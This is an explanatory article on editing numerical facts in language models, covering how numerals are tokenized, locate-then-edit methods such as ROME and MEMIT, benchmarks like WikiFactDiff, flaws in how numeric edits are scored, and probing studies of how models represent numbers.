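# Editing numerical and quantitative facts in language models

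## Numeric facts, triples and how a language model is edited

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing one fact in a language model after training while trying to leave the rest of the model alone. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns many facts in training, but some are wrong from the start and others go out of date. Park and Jo (2026) point out in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that retraining the whole model to fix one fact takes a lot of computation and tends to damage unrelated knowledge.

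Research on editing has mostly used facts about named things, such as the city where a landmark stands or the club a footballer plays for, but many of the facts that go out of date are numbers. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, an editing method that much later work builds on, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They listed numerical knowledge among the things they had not investigated.

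### The triple

Editing researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), meaning a subject, a relation and an object. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" becomes (Space Needle, location, Seattle). An edit keeps s and r and puts a new object, written o\*, in place of o. When Lionel Messi changes clubs, (Messi, plays for, FC Barcelona) becomes (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). The same operation on a number looks like this:

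(New York City, population, 8,336,817) → (New York City, population, 8,804,190)

The old figure is the US Census Bureau's estimate for July 1, 2019, from NYC Planning's *Current Estimates of New York City's Population for July 2019* (2019). The new figure is the census count of April 1, 2020, from NYC Department of City Planning's *New York City's Population Estimates and Trends* (2026).

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) separates relations with a single object, such as date of birth, from relations with several, such as sibling, where a new object is added to the old ones. Population fits neither description well, because the city has one population at any moment and a different one a year later. The figure 8,336,817 remains the estimate for July 2019 even after the census comes out.

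### What a quantity has that "Paris" lacks

In the triple (France, capital, Paris), the object is an entity. Wikidata, the free database from which many editing tests draw their facts, stores each entity as an identifier. Wikimedia's format specification, *JSON*, gives Q60 for New York City and Q30 for the United States. The digits in these identifiers have no numeric meaning. Plain strings of text, numbers and dates are literal objects, and the last two have more structure. A quantity in Wikidata has an amount, a unit and, optionally, a lower and an upper bound. The specification's example is 10.38 square kilometres, with an uncertainty interval from 10.375 to 10.385. A date has a code for its precision, which ranges from a billion years to a day. Either may have qualifiers, such as the point in time of a measurement.

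Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, define a quantity as a numeric value paired with a unit, and a numeric attribute as a numeric property of a particular entity, such as Karl Popper's birth year, 1902. They stress that such values have a natural order, which facts linking two entities lack. Numeric values also have distances between them, so some wrong answers are closer than others. For New York's population, 8,804,000 is off by 190 people and 880,419 by almost eight million, whereas Lyon and Lima are equally wrong as the capital of France.

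The unit matters because the same fact has a different number in each unit. For example, the city's land area is about 300 square miles, or about 778 square kilometres.

Precision is harder to see, because a seven-digit numeral looks exact to the last person. NYC Planning reported a Census Bureau estimate of 8,253,213 for July 2020, carried forward from the 2010 census. The current series starts from the 2020 census and gives 8,751,188 for the same date. The two official figures differ by nearly half a million, so the last few digits of either give very little information about the city. The gap also suggests that the change in the running example is largely a correction of the record, rather than a real gain of 467,373 people in nine months.

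A numeric fact can also be true only for a certain date, and a plain triple has no slot for that date. The figure 8,804,190 is right for April 2020 but wrong for today. The Bureau's estimate for July 2025 is 8,584,629, and the same release revised the July 2024 figure from 8,478,000 to 8,597,000. Some benchmarks, including WikiFactDiff, take their edits from dated changes in Wikidata.

Last, a quantity has many correct written forms, or numerals. The city's population can be written as "8,804,190", "8804190" or "8.8 million". Entities have aliases too, but "NYC" refers to exactly the same city as "New York City", whereas "8.8 million" covers every value that rounds to it. Graders therefore have to decide which forms to accept. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of models on facts about Nigeria, accepts "56,489,800 people" for "56,489,800", where only the unit differs, and "88.9%" for "89%", where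 the value differs slightly.

### How a numeral becomes tokens

A language model reads text as tokens rather than characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the usual way to build the vocabulary, byte pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. The result is haphazard for numbers, so a vocabulary may have a token for 710 but none for 711.

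Many developers have since imposed a rule for splitting numbers. Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 split them into single digits, according to *Benford's Curse* (2025). Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026). A check in *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, and any remaining one or two digits form the last token. The running example then splits as follows, with a dot between tokens.

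| Numeral | Digit by digit | Up to three digits, from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 8336817 | 8 · 3 · 3 · 6 · 8 · 1 · 7 | 833 · 681 · 7 |
| 8804190 | 8 · 8 · 0 · 4 · 1 · 9 · 0 | 880 · 419 · 0 |
| 8,336,817 | 8 · , · 3 · 3 · 6 · , · 8 · 1 · 7 | 8 · , · 336 · , · 817 |
| 8,804,190 | 8 · , · 8 · 0 · 4 · , · 1 · 9 · 0 | 8 · , · 804 · , · 190 |

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the Mistral and Phi tokenizers put an extra token for a leading space before the digits, so even the number 9 takes two tokens.

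The commas are separate tokens that force the digits into the groups a person would use. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 sums of two numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples each time. It got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, which suggests that the grouping caused the improvement. These models date from 2023, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4.

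A long numeral is a multi-token target for editing, so the edited model has to produce several tokens in a row correctly. The usual tests rarely cover this case. Park and Jo count 20,534 of the 20,877 new objects in CounterFact, the set of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, as a single token for Llama 3.

A second consequence is that no single token determines a number's size. The token 880 begins both 8804190 and 880419, so a model that stops one token early gets two of the three tokens right but gives the city a tenth of its population. With commas, the old and new values both begin with 8, so the edit has to change later tokens. Tokens also have no built-in magnitude. Dutulescu and colleagues note that a model has to learn how 153 differs from 154 from the contexts in which the two tokens appear.

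### Layers, activations and MLP blocks

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) is a small two-step network that works on one token position at a time. Each part adds its output to the running vector. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, for token i at layer l,

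$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where h is the running vector, a the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP block. From the last vector the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The vectors are activations, and the model computes them afresh for each prompt. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they determine what each part does to the vectors passing through. An intervention can change either. A change to the activations lasts for one run, a change to the weights until somebody changes them back.

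To find where a fact comes from, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name so that GPT-2 XL no longer gave the right answer, then restored internal states to see which ones recovered it. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the MLP blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same position. They hypothesized that these blocks work like a lookup table that takes in the subject and returns its properties. Locate-then-edit methods, chiefly ROME and its successor MEMIT, rewrite weights in these blocks so that the subject's name leads the model to produce o\*.

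### Four tests of an edit

Efficacy is whether the edited model gives the new object in reply to the prompt used for the edit. After "The population of New York City is", it should write 8,804,190. Researchers measure this more or less strictly. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues counted a success whenever the new object had become more probable than the old one, and with a number that can hold while the likeliest reply is some third value. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the share of the target's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it has the correct earlier tokens in front of it:

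$$\text{Acc} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \mathbf{1}\left[o^*_i = \arg\max_t P(t \mid p, o^*_{<i})\right]$$

Here p is the prompt and $o^*_i$ is the i-th token of the new object. In the three-digit split with commas, the old and new populations share three of five tokens (the 8 and both commas), so a model that still predicts the old figure could score 60%.

Generalization is whether the edited model also gives the new object when the question is reworded. After an edit to New York City's population, for example, it should answer "How many people live in New York City?" with the new figure. This criterion is less clear for quantities, because "How many million people live in New York City?" rewords the question but also calls for a different numeral.

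Specificity measures whether facts that should not change stay the same. Fox 5 NY's *New York City population hits 8.8 million* reported that Los Angeles had nearly 3.9 million people in the same census, and the edited model should still give that figure. It should also give the same land area for New York as before. The usual way to make this test demanding is to check subjects that share the old object, as Meng and colleagues do. For Messi's move, these would be other Barcelona players. This method does not transfer to numbers because it is hard to find a second city with exactly 8,336,817 people. The tester has to choose subjects on some other basis, such as similar size.

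Propagation is whether facts that follow from the edited one change with it. Cohen and colleagues call these changes ripple effects, and other papers test for them under the name portability. They built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits and found that methods that successfully change a fact often fail to change what follows from it. Many of the consequences they test depend on the new object's own facts. For example, an edit to Messi's club should also change his league to the one his new club plays in. The consequences of changing New York City's population to 8,804,190 instead follow by comparison and arithmetic. The answer to "Does New York City have more than 8.5 million people?" should change from no to yes, and the density should rise from about 27,700 people per square mile to about 29,300. Asking whether New York is the largest city in the United States would not test propagation,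 because the answer is yes with either figure.

The edit also implies changes to other facts without determining their new values. In the 2020 census, the counts for the five boroughs add up to exactly 8,804,190. If a model has the 2019 figures for the boroughs, its total after the edit would be 467,373 larger than their sum, and nothing in the triple determines which borough should get the extra people. The four criteria don't establish whether an unchanged answer for Brooklyn is good specificity or failed propagation.

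### A string of digits or a size

Suppose an edited model writes 8,804,190 when asked for the city's population, but answers no when asked whether the city has more than 8.5 million people. It would pass the efficacy test, and probably the generalization test, since both check only whether the model writes the string. Neither test shows whether an edit that makes a model write a certain string of digits also makes it treat the entity as having that size.

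Work on facts in general gives some reason to doubt it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited Llama 3 8B with three recent methods. With the best of them, AlphaEdit, the model wrote the new answer exactly in 78% of cases. They then asked the edited models to choose between the old and new answers, shown side by side, based on the model's own memory. Some runs also included an "uncertain" option. The models picked the new answer much less often than one would expect from their scores on the standard tests. In one case the model wrote "DC Universe" when asked an open question but went back to its original "New Gods" when it had to choose. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance.

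Their questions came from a general question-answering set, and their main results came from one fairly small model. Picking from a printed list is also an unusual way to use a fact, so a model that fails at it may still succeed at other tasks. But people more often use a population figure to compare two cities or work out a rate per person than to recite it, and neither of those tasks involves writing out its seven digits.

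## Numbers in editing benchmarks and how numeric edits are scored

Most published success rates for knowledge editing come from two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact contains no numbers, so a method can score close to 100% on it without changing a quantity. In *WikiFactDiff* (2024), Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues counted 870 distinct objects across CounterFact's 21,919 edits, and every one is an entity. Park and Jo found that about 98% of CounterFact's targets are a single token for both Llama 3 and LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right.

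zsRE is an older question-answering set that researchers adapted for editing. Ammar Khodja and colleagues write that it has no quantities, dates or strings as objects either. That cannot be right for the whole set. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took the specificity questions for a new benchmark from zsRE, and the example they print asks when the clock tower in London was built (answer: 1859). Nobody edits that fact, though. The question only checks that an edit to something else leaves it alone. So the claim can hold at most for the facts that researchers try to change.

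KAMEL, a collection of Wikidata facts that Kalo and Fichtel published in 2022 to test what models know, has much longer answers. Park and Jo turned it into an editing test. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the object is one token long in 16% of the 53,287 facts they started from, two in 22%, three in 21% and four or more in 41%. They covered 54 relations, replaced each object with another of the same relation and token length, and sampled 200 facts at each length from one to four to see how success changes with length. They report results only by length, so a four-token name and a four-token numeral are counted together, though they are not equally hard to complete. After "Massachusetts" a model can guess "Institute of Technology", whereas "125." leaves a hundred possible pairs of digits.

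Benchmarks that collect real changes instead of inventing false facts could include numbers, depending on how they find the changes. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, grouped Wikidata facts by subject and relation and compared their start dates. This works well for facts such as who is prime minister, but a population figure is usually dated to a single point in time, and this search would miss any figure without a start date.

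### WikiFactDiff

WikiFactDiff contains many numeric edits. Ammar Khodja and colleagues built it by comparing two copies of Wikidata, from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. They chose the earlier date to suit the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J and several other open models, so that those models would not know the new facts.

Much of the work was cleaning, which removed subjects and objects without a Wikipedia article. It also removed triples that are incomplete without a qualifier, such as a review score of 83% for the film *Se7en* that doesn't name the reviewer, Rotten Tomatoes. Map coordinates were dropped because tiny rounding differences made identical locations look different. For relations that allow one value at a time, such as population, only the most recent dated value in each copy was kept. Rules then labelled each triple new, obsolete or static, and any group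 of triples that the rules could not fully explain was discarded.

This left 327,688 updates. Most add facts: 155,105 give an existing entity a new relation, and 132,857 describe an entity that did not exist before, such as ChatGPT. Only 32,875 replace one object with another, the only kind of update that editing methods handled at the time.

Population changes were so common among the replacements that Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept only one in fourteen of them, which reduced the set to 10,412 updates. These totals imply that roughly 24,000 of the 32,875 replacements, nearly three quarters, changed a population, and that about 1,700 of those remain in the reduced set. Most of the facts replaced in Wikidata over these two years were therefore numbers, which CounterFact lacks entirely. This reflects how often statistical offices publish figures and volunteers upload them, and people may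 ask about presidents far more often than about the population of a small town. Still, keeping a model's facts current would mean changing many numbers.

Even after the cut, 6,913 of the 12,491 distinct objects in the reduced set are literals (55%), compared with 35,617 of 111,632 in the full set (32%). These literals include numbers, dates and strings, and the counts are of distinct values, not updates. Since each value occurs at least once, at least 33% of the reduced set's 20,824 triples have a literal object.

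Numeric facts also required a different specificity test, because CounterFact tests subjects that share the old object, which cannot work for exact populations. Ammar Khodja and colleagues instead chose similar subjects, each with its own value for the relation. They represented each entity by a list of its links in Wikidata, gave rare links more weight, and took ten comparison facts from the 500 entities with the most similar lists. The lists leave out literals, so Seattle's neighbours have similar links but not necessarily similar populations. The test could therefore miss spillover that mainly affects cities with about the same population.

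### Results on GPT-J

Ammar Khodja and colleagues ran the 10,412 replacements on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested MEND, in which a separately trained network converts a single example into a change of weights. They also tested fine-tuning, which continues training on the new sentence, with and without a limit on how much the weights can change. The last method puts the new fact in front of every question and leaves the weights unchanged. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points. "Gap" is the probability of the new string minus that of the old one, and "damage" is the average drop in the right answer's probability on similar facts.

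| Method | New more probable than old | Gap | New more probable, reworded | Gap, reworded | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 44.6 | −1.4 | 44.4 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 45.9 | 99.5 | 45.7 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning, limited | 72.9 | 12.9 | 53.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| MEND | 99.4 | 64.5 | 96.5 | 28.8 | 1.0 |
| ROME | 99.7 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 59.5 | 0.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
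| New fact in the prompt | 98.9 | 58.6 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 0.3 |

The unedited model already "succeeds" on 44.6% of the updates, so a method that changed nothing would score the same. The success rate also hardly separates the best-scoring methods, since five of the six reach at least 98.9% on the edit prompt. One of these is unlimited fine-tuning, which damaged the model so badly that a measure of variety in the model's text fell from 5.2 to 0.6, a sign of heavy repetition.

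The gap is more informative. It can't exceed the probability of the new string, so ROME's gap of 95.5 points on the edit prompt means that the edited model gave the new string a probability of at least 95.5% on average. When the question is reworded, ROME's success rate falls only from 99.7% to 98.0%, but the gap drops to 59.5 points.

Putting the fact in the prompt had the side effect of lowering the right answer's probability, more on random facts (1.1 points) than on similar ones (0.3). Ammar Khodja and colleagues suspect that an irrelevant opening confuses the model, as when a sentence about the length of a television series precedes a question about a town's population.

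They report that their results mostly agree with those on CounterFact, and conclude that methods do equally well on realistic and invented updates. But they do not break down any result by type of object. The averages mix populations with heads of government and football clubs, so a good score on one type could hide a poor score on another. The dataset and code are public, so numeric objects could be scored separately without new data.

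### The new string against the old one

The comparison of new and old strings is the most common score, and one of WikiFactDiff's own updates shows how it works for a number. Japan's population changes from 125.96M to 125.44M. A tokenizer that keeps up to three digits together splits the old value into 125 · . · 96 · M and the new one into 125 · . · 44 · M. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The shared beginning therefore cancels:

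$$\frac{P(\text{125.44M})}{P(\text{125.96M})} = \frac{P(44 \mid 125.)}{P(96 \mid 125.)} \times \frac{P(\text{M} \mid 125.44)}{P(\text{M} \mid 125.96)}$$

The M is nearly certain in either case, so the result depends on a single token, 44 versus 96. It doesn't matter whether the model would ever begin with 125.

Suppose that after the edit the model starts its answer with 126 in 60% of cases and with 125 in 10%. After "125." it gives 44 a probability of 5% and 96 a probability of 2%. If we treat the decimal point and the M as certain, the new string, 125.44M, has a probability of 0.5% and the old one, 125.96M, has 0.2%. The edit counts as a success because the new string is more probable than the old one, although the model will most likely write 126 million or something close to it. The gap between the two probabilities is only 0.3 percentage points, which would show this failure.

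A third answer can score higher than a name too, but a number has many plausible alternatives close to it, such as 125.5, 125.8 and 126 million, and the comparison includes none of them.

Differences in token count also distort the scores. Suppose a town's population grows from 998,000 to 1,002,000. The old numeral has three tokens (998 · , · 000) and the new one has five (1 · , · 002 · , · 000). Multiplying the token probabilities favors the shorter numeral. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that compares the average likelihood per token. This version favors the longer numeral because its commas and final zeros are easy to predict, so the two methods can give different results for the same edit.

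Liu and colleagues also criticize the comparison as a test of specificity, because it detects damage only if the model moves towards the edit's new answer. After an edit to New York's population, a model might start giving Los Angeles's population as 4.6 million instead of 3.9 million. It would still pass as long as it assigned the correct figure a higher probability than 8,804,190, the new figure for New York.

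The choice of score can change the results even when the edited facts are not numerical. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored the same edits to GPT-J in three ways, using 2,048 CounterFact examples in batches of 16. MEMIT got 86.6% when the score compared the new and old strings, 46.2% when the right answer had to appear in the generated text, and 31.2% when the score was the share of target tokens that the model ranked first. Among the four editors tested, MEMIT came first on the first score and last on the third.

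### Exact match in free generation

A more natural test is to let the model write an answer and look for the target in it. Park and Jo check whether the target occurs anywhere in the generated text, ignoring case. MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two benchmarks that Pohl and colleagues examined, work similarly but also accept listed aliases of the target.

Checking whether a model's output contains the target string works better for names than for numbers. If the target is 125.44M, an output of "125,440,000" has the right value but fails. An alias list would need an entry for every format and acceptable rounding of the quantity. String matching can also accept wrong answers. If the target is 880419, an output of 8804190 would count as correct despite being ten times too large, and a target of 25 would match 1925.

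Pohl and colleagues read 200 answers by hand and found that false matches became more frequent as the model wrote more text. In one case, the prompt asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked. The model wrote about the Italian parliament, then added that he was born in Rome, and the test counted "Rome" as a match. A long answer about a country is likely to contain many figures, so short numeric targets would be especially easy to match by accident.

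Requiring the exact reference string from the first token reduces false matches but also rejects many correct answers. Liu and colleagues asked the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions, and another model judged that 33% of its free answers agreed with the dataset. Even on the questions it answered correctly by that measure, the reference string passed the strict test, meaning every token was the model's first choice, only 0.5% of the time.

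### Teacher forcing

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, regardless of what it predicted for them. In actual use, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In a teacher-forced test on Japan's population, for example, the model is given "125." and predicts only the rest, even if it would have begun with 126.

Yang and colleagues applied six editing methods to three models, one edit at a time, and tested the edits under both the usual editing tests and normal question-answering conditions. Under the usual tests, average success on the edited facts was about 96% on each of three datasets. Under question-answering conditions, it was 44% on zsRE, 56% on CounterFact and 39% on QAEdit, a set they built from existing collections of questions.

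Several things change at once between the two kinds of test, so they also varied them separately on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. These are the results for the two locate-then-edit methods, in percent:

| Change in the test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues from its own tokens, question only | 98.5 → 96.7 | 96.5 → 92.9 |
| Model continues from its own tokens, instruction before the question | 93.0 → 85.1 | 90.7 → 78.6 |
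| Answer ends naturally instead of at the target's length, question only | 95.4 → 47.8 | 88.6 → 46.1 |
| Answer ends naturally instead of at the target's length, instruction before the question | 78.3 → 55.6 | 70.4 → 52.9 |

In these experiments, cutting the answer off inflated both methods' scores more than teacher forcing did, although the paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a teacher-forced test always stops where the target stops. When allowed to finish, the edited models often kept repeating the answer or added something false. One model edited to answer "April 1st" wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

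Cutting off the output at the target's length is especially risky with numbers, because an extra digit changes the value, while extra words after a name usually leave the name readable. Suppose the target is 880419, which is two tokens in Llama 3's scheme, and the model writes 8804190. The test checks only the first two tokens, which are both correct, and misses the final zero.

Another weakness of scoring by the share of correct tokens is that every digit counts the same. If the target is 125.44M and each digit is one token, 925.44M and 125.45M both get six of seven tokens right, even though the first is off by 800 million people and the second by 10,000.

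Liu and colleagues found that the share of reference tokens a model predicts correctly under teacher forcing depends little on whether it knows the answer. On zsRE, Llama 3 predicted 37.6% of these tokens for questions it answered wrongly and 40.6% for questions it answered correctly. This is partly because the beginning of an answer makes much of the rest predictable.

To avoid these problems in specificity tests, Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, without a reference answer. They compare predictions at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. This may be enough for a name, but it can miss damage to a number. If the model's answer for the population of Los Angeles changed from 3.9 to 3.4 million, the first token would still be 3.

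*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure. It reports that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but much worse without it once the changes to the weights become large.

### Tolerance and error on a log scale

Grading the value instead of the string solves the problem of formats. For example, a scorer can accept any answer within 1% of the reference, however the model writes it. Choosing the tolerance is difficult, and research on testing factual knowledge has made more progress on this than editing research has.

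Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Dates make up 32.8% of its answers and numbers make up 15.3%. Yang and colleagues took some of QAEdit's questions from SimpleQA, so their edits probably include numeric ones, although their main results pool all kinds of answer. SimpleQA's original grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, which could be too strict. For example, the reference answer for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and the grader rejected 2,111,532, which is off by 46.

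Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, replaced the rule with a range written into each reference answer. The width depends on the quantity:

| Kind of answer | Accepted range | Share of numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts (up to 50) and inherently exact values | exact | 44% |
| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | about ±1% | 42% |
| Large quantities, generally over 10,000 | about ±5% | 6% |
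| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | no range | 8% |

For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, for example, the reference is 8,282 and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct. The grader treats a vague reply such as "more than 50k" as no attempt. Rewriting the answers this way raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Only about a fifth of the questions are numeric, so the gain on those must have been around ten points. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also uses ranges, which need not be symmetric. It gives the boiling point of triphosgene as 206 °C and accepts 203 to 206.

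These ranges do not transfer well to editing. SimpleQA and the comparable part of the FACTS tests deliberately use facts that stay the same or that the question ties to a date, so their ranges only have to absorb rounding and disagreement between sources. An editing test has to distinguish two values of the same quantity, which can be very close. Japan's two figures differ by 0.4%. A 5% range around 125.44 million extends more than six million either way, twelve times the size of the change, so a model unchanged by the edit would pass. Even a 1% range is too wide. New York's change from 8,336,817 to 8,804,190 is large enough to detect, but the old figure falls outside the 5% range by only about 27,000 people.

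Another option is to measure the size of the error instead of passing or failing each answer. For quantities that range from villages to continents, a log scale is convenient:

$$e = \left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat{y}}{y}\right|$$

Here y is the correct value and ŷ is the model's answer. An answer ten times too large or too small has an error of 1, and one that is double or half the correct value has an error of 0.3. Converting both values from square miles to square kilometres does not change the error, because the conversion factor cancels. The scale is a poor choice for dates, because giving Karl Popper's birth year as 1950 instead of 1902 produces an error of just 0.01. It is also unsuitable for temperatures in Celsius, which can be negative and have an arbitrary zero.

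For Japan, the measures treat some possible answers as follows.

| Answer after the edit | Same string | Within 1% | Log error | Nearer to new value than to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125.44M | yes | yes | 0 | yes |
| 125,440,000 | no | yes | 0 | yes |
| 125 million | no | yes | 0.0015 | yes |
| 126 million | no | yes | 0.0019 | no |
| 125.96M (old value) | no | yes | 0.0018 | no |
| 12.544M | no | no | 1 | yes |

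Log error detects the misplaced decimal point but barely distinguishes the old value from a sensible rounding of the new one. Checking whether an answer is closer to the new value than to the old one does distinguish them, but this check alone would also accept 12.544 million. Combined with a 1% tolerance, it accepts the first three answers and rejects the others, including "126 million", which a model that retained the old figure would give if it rounded.

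## How models represent numerals and the values of entities

An edit to New York City's population could change two things in a model: how it represents a numeral in its text, and the value it associates with the city before it writes any digit. After the model reads "8,804,190", its activations contain information about both the digits and the rough size of the number. The question "What is the population of New York City?" contains no numeral, but for well-known places the activations at the name already roughly predict the model's answer. An edit that targets only the string of digits could leave this associated value unchanged.

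Researchers use probes to study how language models represent numerals and the values of entities. A probe is a simple model that they train to predict a number from a language model's activations and then test on examples it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form, but the language model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes.

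### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with models' arithmetic mistakes. A model that gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. They also asked it for the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed and 92% when the hundreds did, although a model that compared sizes should do much worse when only the units differ.

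This suggested that the model stores each digit separately. To test the idea, Levy and Geva trained one probe per digit position to place the digit t on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(t) = [\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)]$$

The probes place the digits on a circle, where 9 is next to both 8 and 0. They were trained on numbers up to 2,000, with 200 held out for testing. Averaged over the layers from the third on, they recovered every digit of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases accuracy was 20% or less, and a probe for the whole value at once got under 1%. The result for Llama is more surprising because its vocabulary has a single token for every number up to 999, so its input doesn't separate the digits of those numbers.

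Levy and Geva then rotated one digit's position on its circle by half a turn, which should add five to the digit modulo 10, changing 375 to 325, for example. The model produced the exact intended number in 15% of cases when they edited the hundreds or units digit and 10% when they edited the tens digit, and it came close in about half the cases. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circular representations affect the output. Most attempts still failed, and Levy and Geva say the model may also represent the number in other forms, or pass on some information about it before the third layer, where they intervened.

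### Waves

A model could represent the number n by the sine and cosine of n at several frequencies, and a digit's circle is a special case of this. A wave that repeats every 10 would give the last digit, like Levy and Geva's circle for the units, and waves with longer periods would distinguish numbers that are further apart.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe out of such waves. They applied it to the embeddings of number tokens, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer, in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. These models have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. The probe almost always correctly identified integers it had not seen in training. A linear probe did worse, which explains why earlier work had concluded that models represent numbers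 imprecisely. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. It still gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can do accurate arithmetic without that pattern.

Several of the same researchers went beyond embeddings in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), probing every layer of six models as they read ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases, and accuracy fell mainly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text, which is a reason for caution about much of the other work here, since it relies on short templates.

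In tests on numerals of several tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's activation at the last token predicted the token before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numerals longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. New York's population, which is three tokens when written without commas, is short enough for one activation to hold the whole numeral, but a national budget in the trillions would not be.

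### A compressed number line

A circle is a poor way to represent size, because the largest digit is next to the smallest. Comparing sizes is easier with a direction along which larger numbers lie further out, as on a ruler. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for one using numbers around successive powers of ten. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most without using the numbers' values, and measured how the gaps between powers of ten change along it:

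$$f(10^{i+1}) - f(10^i) \approx \alpha\,\beta^i$$

Here f is the average position of the numbers near a given power of ten. On a linear scale, each gap is ten times the one before, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, all the gaps are equal, so β is 1.

In five of six models the numbers were nearly in the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 or more. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) In those five, β ranged from 0.54 in Pythia 2.8B to 1.33 in Llama 3.2 1B, with Mistral 7B at 1.05. The scale is therefore roughly logarithmic, but more closely so in some models than in others. β also depends on the method used to measure it. With partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions that vary together with the known values, β rose to 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Mistral 7B. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that PLS stretches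 the scale to fit the values it is given.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between whole activations rather than choosing a direction. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five short sentences. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithmic scale fitted better in all 16 upper layers of both Llama and Mistral 7B. Cacioli argues that earlier studies reported a linear scale because a smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can work on it.

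Cacioli also calculates that logarithmic size explains 55–63% of the variation in these distances and digit structure only 8–15%, and concludes that digits matter less. This is a weaker test of the digit circles than it seems, because the calculation used how many digits a number has, not which ones. The last digit also hardly varied among the numbers above 10, since all but one of them end in zero.

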